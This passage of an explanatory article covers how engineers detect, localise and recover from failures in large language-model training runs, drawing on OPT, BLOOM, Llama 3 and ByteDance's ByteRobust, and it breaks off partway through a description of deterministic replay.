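# How engineers diagnose new kinds of failure in large AI training runs

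## How a large training run works and what its public records contain

Engineers train a large language model by feeding it text, measuring how badly it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusting its parameters, the billions of stored numbers that determine its output. A training run is one continuous effort of this kind, including any restarts. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes training Meta's 175-billion-parameter model on 992 processors over about two months. BLOOM, a model of similar size from the open research collaboration BigScience, took three and a half months on 384 processors, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*. The processors work in step, so a problem in one soon affects the rest.

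Many interruptions have a familiar cause, and software or a written procedure deals with them. Others don't match any recorded problem, so someone has to work out the cause from measurements, logs and source code. Hugging Face describes the know-how behind large runs as "hidden knowledge" that rarely gets attention. If AI agents (language models that read logs and code, run commands and pursue a task over many steps) took over this work, people might keep only part of that knowledge. Judging how much they would keep requires knowing something about what the engineers look at.

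### One step

A run repeats one cycle, called a step, many thousands of times. The OPT-175B team used batches of about 2 million tokens, or roughly a thousand passages of 2,048 tokens each. BLOOM's run took about three hours for 100 steps, or a little under two minutes per step.

In the forward pass, each layer of the model multiplies its input by matrices of parameters and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer turns them into a probability for every possible next token. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over the batch, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) reports a final loss of 2.03 for a 2-billion-parameter model at Argonne National Laboratory. That loss corresponds to a typical $p$ of about 13 percent.

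The backward pass applies the chain rule from the loss back to the first layer to compute the gradient, which measures, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed. Processors that handled different parts of the batch then average their gradients. Each worker process, usually one per processor, is called a rank. The averaging is a collective operation, so every rank in a group must take part, and all of them must run their collective operations in the same order. A rank that arrives early waits for the others.

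The software then applies gradient clipping, a safety measure that limits the size of the correction. It computes the gradient norm, $\lVert g \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$, which measures the correction's overall size, and if the norm exceeds a threshold, it scales the whole gradient down to fit. Zhang and colleagues used a threshold of 1.0 and, for a while, 0.3. Clipping limits the harm that one abnormal gradient can do, but if a single entry is extremely large, the scaling also shrinks every legitimate entry to almost nothing.

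Only then does the optimiser change the parameters. The usual choice, AdamW, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2$$

Apart from small corrections, the optimizer moves the parameter by the learning rate times $m/\sqrt{v}$. A wrong gradient continues to affect later updates. With OPT's settings, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, about 35 percent of its contribution to $m$ and 60 percent of its contribution to $v$ remain after ten steps.

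The running averages also go into the checkpoint, the saved state from which a run can resume. Foreman lists its other contents as the parameters, the learning-rate schedule, the step number, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. For a 20-billion-parameter model, the checkpoint takes up 232 gigabytes. If the software saved the checkpoint after a fault, restarting from it also brings back the damage.

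### Sixteen processors, and one wrong number

A model of this size does not fit on one processor, so engineers split the work in several ways at once. Data parallelism gives each copy of the model a different share of the batch. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across processors. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different processors and sends the batch through them in small portions called micro-batches, so that fewer processors are idle.

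The Chinese-language tutorial *Megatron入门 张量并行* (2026) combines all of these on two machines with eight processors each, g0 to g15. There are two copies of the model. Each copy consists of four pipeline stages, and each stage spreads its matrices over two processors:

| | Copy A, first half | Copy A, second half | Copy B, first half | Copy B, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | g0 | g1 | g2 | g3 |
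| Stage 2 | g4 | g5 | g6 | g7 |
| Stage 3 | g8 | g9 | g10 | g11 |
| Stage 4 | g12 | g13 | g14 | g15 |

NVIDIA's *core.parallel_state*, which documents a module in its Megatron training software, gives the general formula for this numbering. Here it reduces to rank $= t + 2d + 4p$, where $t$ is the half of the matrix, $d$ the copy and $p$ the stage, all counted from zero. An engineer who reads "rank 7" in an error message can use the formula to work out that the process belongs to copy B, stage 2, second half, and which ranks it communicates with.

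Suppose g5 gets one multiplication wrong during the forward pass. Within the layer, g4 and g5 add up their partial results, so both now hold a wrong activation. They pass it to g8 and g9, which pass their own results to g12 and g13, where the loss for that micro-batch comes out wrong. The backward pass carries the error from stage 4 to stage 1, and all eight processors of copy A end up with wrong gradients. The copies then average their gradients, g0 with g2, g5 with g7, and so on down the table. Before the step ends, all sixteen processors have wrong gradients and apply them.

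Averaging over a hundred copies divides an ordinary error in one copy by a hundred, but it doesn't remove an infinity or a NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as infinity minus infinity), because any sum that contains one is itself infinite or NaN.

Copies A and B still agree perfectly afterwards, which makes the fault harder to diagnose. Both applied the same wrong average, so comparing their parameters reveals nothing, and an engineer who wants to find g5 has to look at values from before the exchange. If g5 had made its error after the exchange, while updating its own parameters, then g5 and g7 would differ and a simple comparison would expose the fault. Many runs give up even that check to save memory. In schemes called ZeRO and fully sharded data parallelism, each rank stores only a slice of the state that every copy would otherwise hold in full, and ranks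 fetch the missing slices from each other when they need them, so a sliced value has no second stored copy to compare it with.

Expert parallelism gives errors another route between copies. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. If copy A's processors hold half of the experts and copy B's hold the other half, tokens cross between the copies inside the layer, and an error in g5 can reach copy B's tokens as early as the forward pass. The router's choice is also all-or-nothing, so a tiny numerical difference may send a token to a different expert.

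### Number formats

Processors store each number in a fixed number of bits. The exponent bits determine the range of sizes, and the fraction bits how finely the format can tell neighbouring values apart. FP32 uses 32 bits. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 and divide them differently, as Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, set out:

| | FP32 | FP16 | BF16 |
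|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent bits / fraction bits | 8 / 23 | 5 / 10 | 8 / 7 |
| Largest value | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 65,504 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| Smallest normal value above 0 | about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| Next value above 1 | 1.00000012 | 1.00098 | 1.0078 |
| A counter that adds ones stalls at | 16,777,216 | 2,048 | 256 |

In the last row, an FP16 counter starts at zero and the processor adds 1 to it 10,000 times. The count is correct up to 2,048. Above that, FP16 can represent only even numbers, so the next value is 2,050. The true sum, 2,049, lies exactly halfway between the two, and the standard rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last binary digit is zero, which is 2,048. The counter therefore stays at 2,048 for the remaining 7,952 additions. The processor follows its specification throughout and raises no error.

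Adding the same 1s in a hundred groups of a hundred, and then adding the group totals, still in FP16, gives 9,936. The order of addition changes the result, so two healthy runs will disagree in their last digits if they group their sums differently, perhaps only because they use different numbers of processors. Engineers who compare a suspect run with a trusted one first have to rule this out as the cause of any difference.

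Numerical analysts call the loss of small values in large sums "swamping", and *Adaptive Loss Scaling for Mixed Precision Training* (2019) applies the term to training. The optimiser update is most vulnerable because it is usually tiny compared with the parameter. In *Mixed Precision Training* (2017), Narang, Diamos and colleagues point out that an FP16 update vanishes once the parameter is more than 2,048 times larger. They solve this by keeping a master copy of the parameters in FP32, updating that copy, and rounding it to 16 bits for the forward and backward passes. On a Mandarin speech model, updating the 16-bit parameters directly reduced accuracy by 80 percent in relative terms, while using the master copy matched full FP32 training.

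FP16 has a second weakness, its narrow range. Gradients are often so small that FP16 rounds them to zero. The same paper introduced loss scaling against this:

1. Multiply the loss by a factor $S$ before the backward pass. By the chain rule, every gradient grows by the same factor.
2. Run the backward pass in FP16, where the enlarged gradients survive.
3. Divide the gradients by $S$ before clipping and updating.

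An image-detection network that diverged without scaling trained normally with $S = 8$. If $S$ is too large, gradients overflow to infinity, so later software adjusts it during the run. After an overflow, the software skips the update and lowers $S$, and after a stretch of steps without one, it raises $S$ again. All ranks must use the same $S$ at every step. A steadily falling $S$ therefore shows that gradients keep overflowing.

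BF16 makes most of this unnecessary because it covers nearly the same range as FP32. Hugging Face reports that the BLOOM team spent several months on a 104-billion-parameter model in FP16, called it "a complete failure", and switched to BF16. BF16 is less precise than FP16, so the team added up gradients in FP32. BF16 became the standard for large runs, although Qi and colleagues argue for going back to FP16 in reinforcement learning, where they find that BF16's rounding does more harm than FP16's limited range.

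### What engineers can see

Nobody can inspect hundreds of billions of numbers at every step. Engineers watch summaries, and every summary has faults that it cannot register.

| Signal | What it measures | What can go wrong without showing in it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average prediction error over the batch | Errors on a few ranks or in a small share of the data |
| Gradient norm | Overall size of the correction | A correction of normal size in the wrong direction |
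| Activation sizes | Magnitude of the layers' outputs | Wrong values of ordinary size; anything in a layer that nobody logs |
| Throughput | Tokens per second | Wrong results at full speed |
| Logs | Messages that programmers chose to write | Whatever the programmers did not foresee |
| Hardware counters | Temperatures, network retries, detected memory errors | Errors in circuits that have no checker |
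| Evaluation scores | Test results on saved checkpoints | Recent damage; small damage within the noise |

The signals also differ in timing. When Foreman and his colleagues tried to start an 80-billion-parameter model, the gradient norm went to infinity one step before the loss failed. The loss was still flat at about 12.9 at that point, so someone watching only the loss would have had no warning. The loss can also move when nothing is wrong. In the 2-billion-parameter run, it stepped down each time the team changed the mixture of training data.

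A metric for the whole run rarely shows where a fault is. One slow rank, for instance, lowers throughput across the run because the other ranks wait for it. The gradient norm is a single number for all parameters, and a jump in it could come from the data, the learning rate, a bug or a bad processor. To locate the fault or identify its cause, engineers need the same measurements by rank and by layer, which they have only if someone chose to record them before the failure.

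### What counts as a novel failure

A novel failure is one that no existing automatic rule or written procedure identifies, so whether a failure is novel depends on the organisation and the date. Hugging Face recounts that before BLOOM's training began, the software hung when the team first ran it on 48 machines. It stopped hanging after the team split the optimiser's parameter groups into smaller ones and changed a setting that controls how the processors launch work. The problem was novel to that team at the time, but it is routine for a team with the fix in its handbook. If the handbook disappears and the people who remember the fix leave, the problem becomes novel again.

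"Identifies" has to mean more than detecting a failure, which is only one of four tasks that are easily confused. Detecting a failure means noticing that the run is not behaving as it should. Localising it means narrowing it down to a machine, a layer, a batch of data or a line of code. Explaining it means giving a cause from which one can predict what would happen if something were changed. Repairing it means getting the run going again in a way that lasts.

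On 23 May 2026 one of Argonne's runs logged step 37 and then stopped producing output, with no error message and no crashed process. After thirty minutes without output, a watchdog program killed the job. With no evidence about which machine was at fault, the software replaced the one that hosted rank 0 and restarted the run, which continued until its time allocation ended at step 296. Foreman presents this as a success for automatic recovery, and it was, but the software recovered from the hang without identifying its cause. The replaced machine may have been faulty, or the cause may have been a rare timing error in the code that did not recur. The rule matched only a symptom, so by the definition above the failure was still novel when the run resumed.

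Explanations also vary in how well the evidence supports them. The 80-billion-parameter model failed within 14 steps under three different optimisers. Foreman infers that BF16 arithmetic at that model's layer width caused the failures, since a badly tuned optimiser would not explain three similar ones. The inference is reasonable, but the three attempts had much in common besides the number format. An FP32 run with the same settings would test the inference directly.

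### The public records

Day-by-day logbooks are the richest source, because people wrote them before they knew how things would turn out. The best known is Meta's logbook for OPT-175B. A reader's forum post, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, describes it as 114 pages long and the round-the-clock work of nine people. Meta published it partly to show how much human effort a run takes when it becomes unstable, according to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022). BigScience kept chronicles of its failed 104-billion-parameter experiments, the preparations for BLOOM and the BLOOM run itself. It also put live measurement charts and intermediate checkpoints online during training (BigScience, 2022). ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), a list by Stas Bekman and Sam Foreman, adds logs for GLM-130B, from the Chinese group THUDM, and for Hugging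 Face's IDEFICS-80B, as well as a section of the BloombergGPT paper.

Retrospectives are easier to read but less reliable about how a diagnosis went, because the people writing them already know the outcome. Hugging Face describes BLOOM's main run as "surprisingly smooth and without major problems", with hardware failures as the main trouble. Foreman, in a table of well-known runs, summarizes the same run as "frequent loss spikes". A reader has to check the chronicles to find out which is right.

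Technical reports condense events further. The OPT paper covers two months of interventions in a few paragraphs and refers readers to the logbook for details. It lists several remedies the team tried for divergence and briefly describes how each worked out, but omits most of the reasoning that led from one to the next. Production studies, in which companies count failures over many jobs on their clusters, can show how common a class of failure is, but they describe each incident mostly by its category and duration. In recorded talks, speakers mention embarrassments that a paper would omit, but usually without the data needed to check their account.

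All of these sources overrepresent solved cases. Engineers tend to write up incidents whose cause they found, while an incident that went away after a restart gets at most a line in a log. The records are therefore useful for studying how successful diagnoses proceed, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often diagnosis succeeds.

The public records also come disproportionately from open teams. *BLOOM* (BigScience Workshop, 2024) observes that well-resourced organisations develop most large language models and frequently keep them from the public. Training logs are frequently withheld too. The closed laboratories that train the leading models of 2026 publish little about how their runs fail, and no known logbook from any of them compares with Meta's. The detailed public logs come mostly from runs between 2021 and 2023 that used about a thousand processors or fewer, whereas Foreman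 lists 16,000 for Meta's later Llama 3. Some of the problems these logs record, such as those caused by FP16's narrow range, have since become rare. Failures that appear only at the largest scale, or only in newer methods such as reinforcement learning on long tasks, are documented in much less detail.

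## Which failures machines recover from and which reach a person

After a run stops, the software or an engineer can restart it from the last checkpoint on the same machines, replace some machines before restarting, or hold the run while someone looks for the cause. A plain restart is enough if the fault was transient, such as a network link that dropped out for a second. Replacing machines works if the fault is in one of the machines removed. Neither helps with a bug in the code, which will stop the run again on the new machines.

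Repeated failures help engineers tell program faults from machine faults. NVIDIA's account of its DGX Cloud service gives a rule for NaN errors. If the error recurs at the same step and on the same rank after that rank has moved to a different machine, the program is probably at fault. If it keeps recurring on one machine without that pattern, the machine is probably at fault. The rule needs at least two failures, so engineers can't use it to decide what to do after the first.

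### How often a person steps in

Meta has published failure counts for three large training efforts, each defined differently. For OPT-175B, Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, excluded the ones that failed and resumed from the last checkpoint. The team also estimated that there were 70 or more automatic restarts by subtracting the manual restarts from the over 100 machines it had replaced, which is accurate only if each restart removed one machine.

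*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training a 405-billion-parameter model. The run was interrupted 466 times, including 47 planned interruptions for firmware upgrades or changes to the configuration or data. About 78 percent of the 419 unexpected interruptions had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. The run needed "significant manual intervention" only three times.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent count, from a job that Meta runs repeatedly on about 32,000 processors. Numerical errors and silent data corruption (wrong results from hardware that raises no error signal) caused 37 of the job's interruptions. These interruptions often needed manual investigation, which took several hours to several days.

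| | OPT-175B | Llama 3 405B | Recurring job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 992 | up to 16,384 | about 32,000 |
| What the count covers | Restarts after hardware failures | Unexpected interruptions | Unexpected interruptions |
| Count | 35+ manual, 70+ automatic (estimate) | 419 | 678 |
| Hardware share | All, by definition | About 78% | 78% |
| Known human work | 35+ restarts | 3 "significant" interventions | Many of 37 numerical cases (5.5%) |

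On these figures, the share of failures that needed a person fell from about a third for OPT to under 1 percent for Llama 3. Better automation probably explains much of the drop, but the two counts also used different thresholds for manual work. The OPT count included pausing the run to test machines, while the Llama 3 paper counts only "significant" interventions and doesn't define the term. It reports three of these, but six interruptions from silent data corruption. Either automation handled at least three of those six, or engineers worked on some of them and the work wasn't counted as significant.

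Automation can restart a run without identifying the cause, as it did at Argonne, so the three interventions are also not a count of novel failures. In the recurring job, 61 interruptions are labeled as communication timeouts, which means only that some rank waited too long for the others, and seven are labeled "unknown". Together they make up 10 percent of the total. None of these counts includes faults that slow the run or damage the model without stopping the run.

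Small changes in what is counted can change even a simple failure rate. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta for a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that figure is 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones. Unexpected interruptions came every 3.1 hours, and those with a hardware cause about every four hours. The counts in the Llama 3 breakdown are also safer to use than its percentages. The counts add up to 419, but the 148 interruptions from faulty processors are 35 percent of that total, not the printed 30.1 percent.

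### What changes at 100,000 processors

The Llama 3 figures give a rate that one can apply to other sizes:

$$\frac{16{,}384 \times 54 \times 24}{419} \approx 51{,}000 \text{ processor-hours per interruption}$$

At the same rate, a run on 100,000 processors would be interrupted about every half hour. This assumes that failures are independent and that each processor, with its share of the network and other equipment, fails as often in a large cluster as in a small one.

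The second assumption looks optimistic. Salpekar and colleagues measured 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day at 32,000 processors. At that rate, a job on 100,000 processors, with eight per server, would be interrupted every 50 minutes, but their figure for that size is every 18 minutes. A cluster that large spans several buildings and has longer network routes and more switches, which may explain part of the gap. The smaller job had also run often enough for engineers to remove its most common faults. Faulty processors, once its leading cause of interruptions, had fallen to fourth place.

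Restarting also takes longer in larger runs. The software has to find replacement machines, reconnect every processor, load the checkpoint and run a slow first training step. Reconnecting alone took 17 seconds on 16,000 processors and about 200 seconds on 98,000. If a restart takes ten minutes and a failure occurs every 18 minutes, only eight of every 18 minutes, or 44 percent, go to training.

Meta's engineers responded by dividing the run into 12 copies of the model and restarting only the copy that contains the fault. The whole run then stops for three minutes and works at eleven-twelfths of its capacity for the next seven:

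$$\frac{8 + 7 \times \frac{11}{12}}{18} \approx 80\%$$

The three minutes come from a single short test on 98,000 processors in which the team deliberately killed one copy, so the 80 percent is a projection, not a result from a long run. Still, failures are frequent enough that it is hard to involve a person in every one. If the rest of the run continued while an engineer spent an hour and a half on one failure, five more would occur.

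### How ByteRobust restarts a run before anyone knows the cause

ByteRobust, a system built by TikTok's parent company ByteDance, is designed to isolate a fault quickly, even if that means removing healthy machines, and leave the exact cause for later. Wan and colleagues divide failures into explicit ones, where an error message or exit code clearly indicates the problem, and implicit ones, such as hangs, slowdowns and NaN values, which come with no such indication. Over three months and 778,135 training jobs, their categories add up to 39,687 explicit and 6,096 implicit failures. Engineers also stopped jobs 9,582 times to change code or data. With so many jobs, most must have been small, so these proportions don't describe a typical large run.

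Explicit failures usually took about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to locate. Implicit ones could take far longer. Engineers once spent more than an hour and a half manually diagnosing a hang. In another case, they needed over eight hours of offline tests to find processors that computed wrong results.

ByteRobust works through its remedies in an order that starts with the quickest:

1. While the run is going, a monitor checks the network, the processors and the operating system at intervals of seconds. If a processor becomes unavailable or a disk fails, the software evicts that machine at once. It tolerates a few network alerts first, because links often recover by themselves.
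2. If the logs show an ordinary programming error in an identifiable part of the code, the software returns to an earlier version of the code.
3. If the run crashes or the loss becomes NaN without a clear culprit, the software suspends training. It tests the processors, then the connections within each machine, then those between neighbouring machines, and evicts any machine that fails.
4. If every machine passes, the software treats the fault as transient and restarts the run unchanged.
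5. If the run fails again, the software removes recent code changes. If training then works, the responsible team examines its code while the run continues.
6. If even that fails, the software replays a reduced version of the job on different groups of machines to find the one at fault.

ByteRobust handles hangs and slowdowns separately because the ordinary measurements don't show which machine is at fault. It collects each process's stack trace, a list of the functions the process is in the middle of executing. It then groups identical traces, assumes the largest groups are healthy and looks for what the remaining machines have in common.

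In the paper's example of a hang, machines 0 to 11 have finished the backward pass and are waiting to combine gradients. Machine 15 is stuck in an earlier collective operation, machine 14 is trying to send data, and machines 12 and 13 are waiting to receive it. Machines 12 to 15 form one pipeline, so the software evicts all four and restarts the run. Perhaps only one was faulty, but the software doesn't need to identify which one blocked the others. For a slowdown, it repeats the comparison five times, ten seconds apart, and evicts the group with the most outliers in total.

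On a job with 9,600 processors, a pipeline covers eight machines. Removing a pipeline usually takes out one or two faulty machines along with six or seven healthy ones. Standby machines, already tested and with their software installed, take over the work.

Wan and colleagues give results for two production runs on 9,600 processors. One trained a conventional model for three months, the other a mixture-of-experts model for one month:

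| How the incident ended | Conventional model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks, then eviction and restart | 128 | 71 |
| Eviction of a suspect group after a hang or slowdown | 15 | 9 |
| Return to earlier code | 12 | 14 |
| Planned change of code or data | 20 | 31 |

The run on the conventional model spent up to 97 percent of its elapsed time on productive training. There was no comparable run without ByteRobust, so it is unclear how much the system contributed to this. Comparisons for individual kinds of failure are more informative. After a CUDA error, a general error from the processor's software, ByteRobust took 93 seconds on average from locating the fault to a successful restart, while targeted stress tests alone took 518 seconds. Failures involving NaN values still took 71 minutes on average and two hours at worst.

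Across 19 large jobs, immediate eviction resolved 32.5 percent of failures, a plain restart 22.7 percent, a return to earlier code 9.2 percent and the group replay 1.2 percent. These add up to about 66 percent, and the paper does not break down the rest, so the results are not evidence that the software resolved every failure by itself. The software used plain restarts after its tests had found nothing wrong, so it is also unclear why those restarts worked.

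NVIDIA claims less than 1 percent hardware downtime on runs of 2,000 to 10,000 processors. It calculates this figure as hardware's share of all downtime, not as the share of running time lost, so the figure can't be compared with ByteDance's 97 percent.

### When it pays to look for the cause

The main reason to act without a diagnosis is to avoid leaving processors idle. Suppose a run uses 9,600 processors in 1,200 machines, and each restart stops it for ten minutes. If it saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a failure destroys 15 minutes of work on average. Each failure then loses 25 minutes, or 4,000 processor-hours. Suppose also that a diagnosis by hand takes an hour and a half, as with ByteDance's hang, and that testing a group of eight evicted machines takes three days.

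| Response | Cost in processor-hours |
|---|---|
| Restart; the fault never returns | 4,000 |
| Evict eight machines, restart, and test the eight separately | 8,600 |
| Hold the whole run for a diagnosis by hand, then restart | 18,400 |
| Restart; the fault returns four times | 20,000 |

Evicting the group takes up less than half as much machine time as holding the run, even with three days of tests on machines that are mostly healthy. The table leaves out standby machines. ByteDance planned for four on a 1,024-machine job. Keeping four ready for this whole run, over three months, would take up as much machine time as stopping it for about seven hours, or three minutes for each of the 143 evictions on the conventional model. Salpekar and colleagues found that obtaining machines without standbys could take up to five minutes, so a small pool plausibly saves at least as much machine time as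 it uses.

Holding the run makes sense only if the fault would otherwise keep coming back. Let $D$ be the time the diagnosis takes, $r$ the time lost per failure, $k$ the number of later failures that a correct diagnosis would prevent, and $p$ the chance of reaching one. Stopping to investigate pays if

$$p \times k \times r > D$$

With the figures above, a diagnosis that is certain to succeed has to prevent at least four more failures to break even. If the software saves a checkpoint at every step, as ByteRobust can, a failure destroys almost no work, $r$ falls to ten minutes, and the break-even point rises to nine failures. Better recovery therefore weakens the financial case for understanding a failure. The number of processors doesn't appear in the formula, because holding the run and restarting it both idle all of them. It does affect the cost of testing evicted machines separately,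 which becomes a smaller part of the total as the run grows.

Some faults recur often enough to matter. Salpekar and colleagues traced the 37 numerical interruptions in their recurring job to seven machines, so at least 30 were repeats. At 25 minutes each, 30 repeats would take up more than twelve hours of the run. Testing seven machines takes little time by comparison, but engineers first had to find them among roughly 4,000, and ordinary tests can miss such machines. ByteDance found that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught only 70 percent of the cases it should have. A machine that passes in step 3 may therefore be the one that caused the failure, and the plain restart in step 4 returns it to the run.

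Eviction can also remove every faulty machine without fixing the underlying problem. In Meta's recurring job, a growing number of storage drives failed because of a bug in their firmware, the software built into the drive. Automation found and removed the affected servers, but a replacement drive with the same firmware would have the same bug. Only someone who looks across the failures can discover that they share a cause. Eviction is also the wrong response to errors in user code, which caused 41 of the 62 illegal-memory-access errors in one month of ByteDance's jobs on more than 2,000 processors. The other 21 came from the infrastructure.

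The calculation also leaves out what engineers learn. Someone has to understand a failure before they can write a reliable rule for it, and a diagnosis that takes more time than it saves on one run may save time on the next ten. That benefit is hard to estimate, and it may go to a different team from the one whose run was stopped.

Engineers can avoid much of the conflict between restarting a run and investigating its failure by continuing the investigation outside the run. ByteDance did this after a run hung during a model evaluation. ByteRobust evicted six machines and resumed training, and several days of background tests then found defective computing cores in two of the six. This works when the fault stays with the evicted machines. If the fault depends on the code, the data or the timing of the full run, the evicted machines may all pass their tests, and engineers will have only the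 logs and traces saved before the restart.

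## Deciding whether an odd measurement is a fault

When the loss jumps but training continues, engineers first have to decide whether anything is wrong.

Suppose the loss jumps, stays high for fifty steps and then falls back. A few batches of unusual text could cause this harmlessly. The learning rate could be too high for this stage of training. The code could contain a race, an error in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Or a processor could have multiplied two numbers wrongly. In each case the optimiser applies an abnormal update, the model predicts worse for a while, and later updates repair most of the damage. The shape of the curve mostly reflects how the model recovers, so it's a poor guide to the cause. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) that hardware faults can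 produce short-lived spikes in the loss and the gradient norm, which are also the usual signs of a bad learning rate.

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at ByteDance usually blamed the software first. They often spent days or weeks investigating it and suspected the hardware only after ruling out everything else.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team described the same difficulty in a recorded discussion in April 2025. A team member estimated that things that looked really bad turned out fine about half the time, and said a lower share would mean the team wasn't looking closely enough. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the recording, includes a remark that judging a run's health from noisy signals is sometimes like "reading tea leaves". The team had built systems to distinguish between hardware faults, corruption, machine-learning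 bugs and race conditions. It also kept investigating a crash that occurred only once in hundreds or thousands of steps, and traced it to a summation error in PyTorch, a training library.

"Half the time" is an estimate from a conversation, not a count, but the reasoning behind it is sound. A team whose alarms are always right has probably set its thresholds so high that it misses real faults.

### Setting a threshold

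*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models whose flagship has 375 billion parameters, defines a loss spike with a score:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{s_t}$$

Here $y_t$ is the loss at step $t$, $m_t$ is the median loss over a trailing window that covers 1 percent of the run, and $s_t$ estimates how much the loss normally varies. A score above 5 counts as a spike. Using the median keeps one extreme value from shifting the baseline.

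If the noise followed a normal distribution, a healthy run would exceed this threshold about once in 3.5 million steps. Over 500,000 steps, a single metric would raise a false alarm in about one run in seven. A team that applied the same rule to 1,000 metrics, split by layer and by rank, would get about 140 false alarms per run.

*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) tested monitors with thresholds as wide as 12 to 20 standard deviations, and they still raised false alarms on a healthy run in all three trials. The monitors took their normal range from other healthy runs, which had settled at slightly different levels. On one measure of the model's internal representations, one run stood at 814.2 and two others at 812.9 and 813.1, while the noise within a run was only 0.5. Comparing a run with its own recent measurements avoids this problem but misses slow drift, because the baseline drifts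 too.

Once the rule flags a spike, engineers still have to decide what to do. In the run that *K2-V2* (2025) describes, the team kept training through a narrow spike but rolled back after a cluster of wide ones. The team was judging the likely damage, which it could do without knowing the cause. Other metrics may not help much. *K2-Horizon* found that the gradient norm gave little warning of spikes, unlike in Foreman's failed runs.

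Some checks need no threshold. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) describes software that tests rules about a run's internal state, for example that parallel ranks agree where they should, or that an optimiser step changes the parameters. Such a check can detect an error before the loss changes, but only if the error breaks one of the rules.

### How little the loss reveals

Zheng and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into a training run to see how much they would show in the loss. They changed 10 percent of the values in its tensors, the arrays of numbers that pass between operations, by 1 percent in one test and 10 percent in another, and compared the loss with that of an unmodified run over about 6,000 steps. At first the loss differed by less than 0.1, or less than 5 percent, and the difference became harder to see as training went on.

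The experiment compared the curves and not the quality of the finished models, so it doesn't show that the errors were harmless. Averaging is also best at hiding small errors spread over many values, whereas a single infinite value would probably have shown up within a step. Still, in a separate test with injected errors, monitoring the loss caught only 16 percent of them, on average 127 steps late. Monitoring the gradient norm caught 17 percent, on average 109 steps late.

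The faults that cause the largest jumps in the loss may not do the most harm, either. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) first repeated fault-free runs of two small models to see how much healthy runs differ. During training, the loss differed by up to 0.009 in one model and 0.003 in the other, but by the end it differed by less than 0.0005 in both. They then injected errors into different parts of the forward pass. Errors in the queries and keys, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, barely changed the loss when they occurred but left the largest differences at the end. Errors elsewhere often caused bigger jumps that faded. These were brief, artificial faults in models of about 130 million parameters, so the ranking may not hold for large runs. Still, the results suggest that a team that investigates only large jumps will miss some of the faults that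 matter.

Even a lasting difference may be harmless. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compared training on machines known to be faulty with training on a healthy one. The loss was nearly identical, but the parameters drifted steadily apart. When the researchers fine-tuned models on the same machines, the models' answers disagreed no more than they would if the training data were shuffled differently.

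A real bug can first change the loss by far less than healthy runs differ from each other. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a race condition in a ByteDance run that first changed the loss at step 3081, by 0.00001. That is about a fortieth of the final gap between Xia's healthy runs, though Xia's models were much smaller. The change was visible only because the suspect run and a correct reference run had exactly the same loss at step 3080.

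### Why healthy runs differ

Two runs of the same program rarely match that closely unless someone has arranged it. Most of the differences come from rounding, which depends on the order of addition. Many ordinary events change that order:

| Source | How it arises on healthy hardware | How engineers remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness and data order | A different seed or shuffle | Restore the seeds, the random-number state and the position in the data |
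| Order of addition inside a processor | Parallel threads add their results in whatever order they finish | Use kernels (routines that run on the processor) with a fixed order |
| Kernel choice | The software times several versions of a kernel and picks the fastest | Turn off automatic tuning and fix the library versions |
| Network layout | After a link fails, the communication library groups its sums differently | Fix the communication algorithm and the number of channels |
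| Scale | With fewer processors, the software divides and combines operations differently | Keep the layout inside each copy of the model unchanged |

Zheng and colleagues ran one configuration on five network layouts and found loss differences of up to roughly 0.01 within 100 steps. A failed network card can change the layout during a run, so a restart on the same machines may not repeat the original arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues describe a case where engineers spent three days on a mismatch that came only from the network layout.

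Differences in scale cause the most trouble in practice, because engineers can rarely afford to repeat a failure on thousands of processors, so they try to reproduce it on a few dozen. Zheng and colleagues compared healthy runs on 64 and 128 processors with a 64-processor run that included a faulty processor. Changing the scale shifted the loss more than the faulty processor did. An engineer who saw only the loss curves from a smaller test could easily have blamed healthy hardware or judged a faulty machine to be healthy. Defective processors vary a great deal, though, so a worse one might have stood out.

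### Deterministic replay

Deterministic replay removes these differences, so that healthy hardware repeats part of a run bit for bit. Engineers then no longer have to judge how large a difference is suspicious, since a single changed bit counts. The procedure has four steps:

1. Restore a complete checkpoint from before the anomaly.
2. Repeat the same steps on the same data, with the same code, kernels and order of communication.
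3. Compute a short fingerprint of each important tensor, before copies of the model average their gradients and spread any error.
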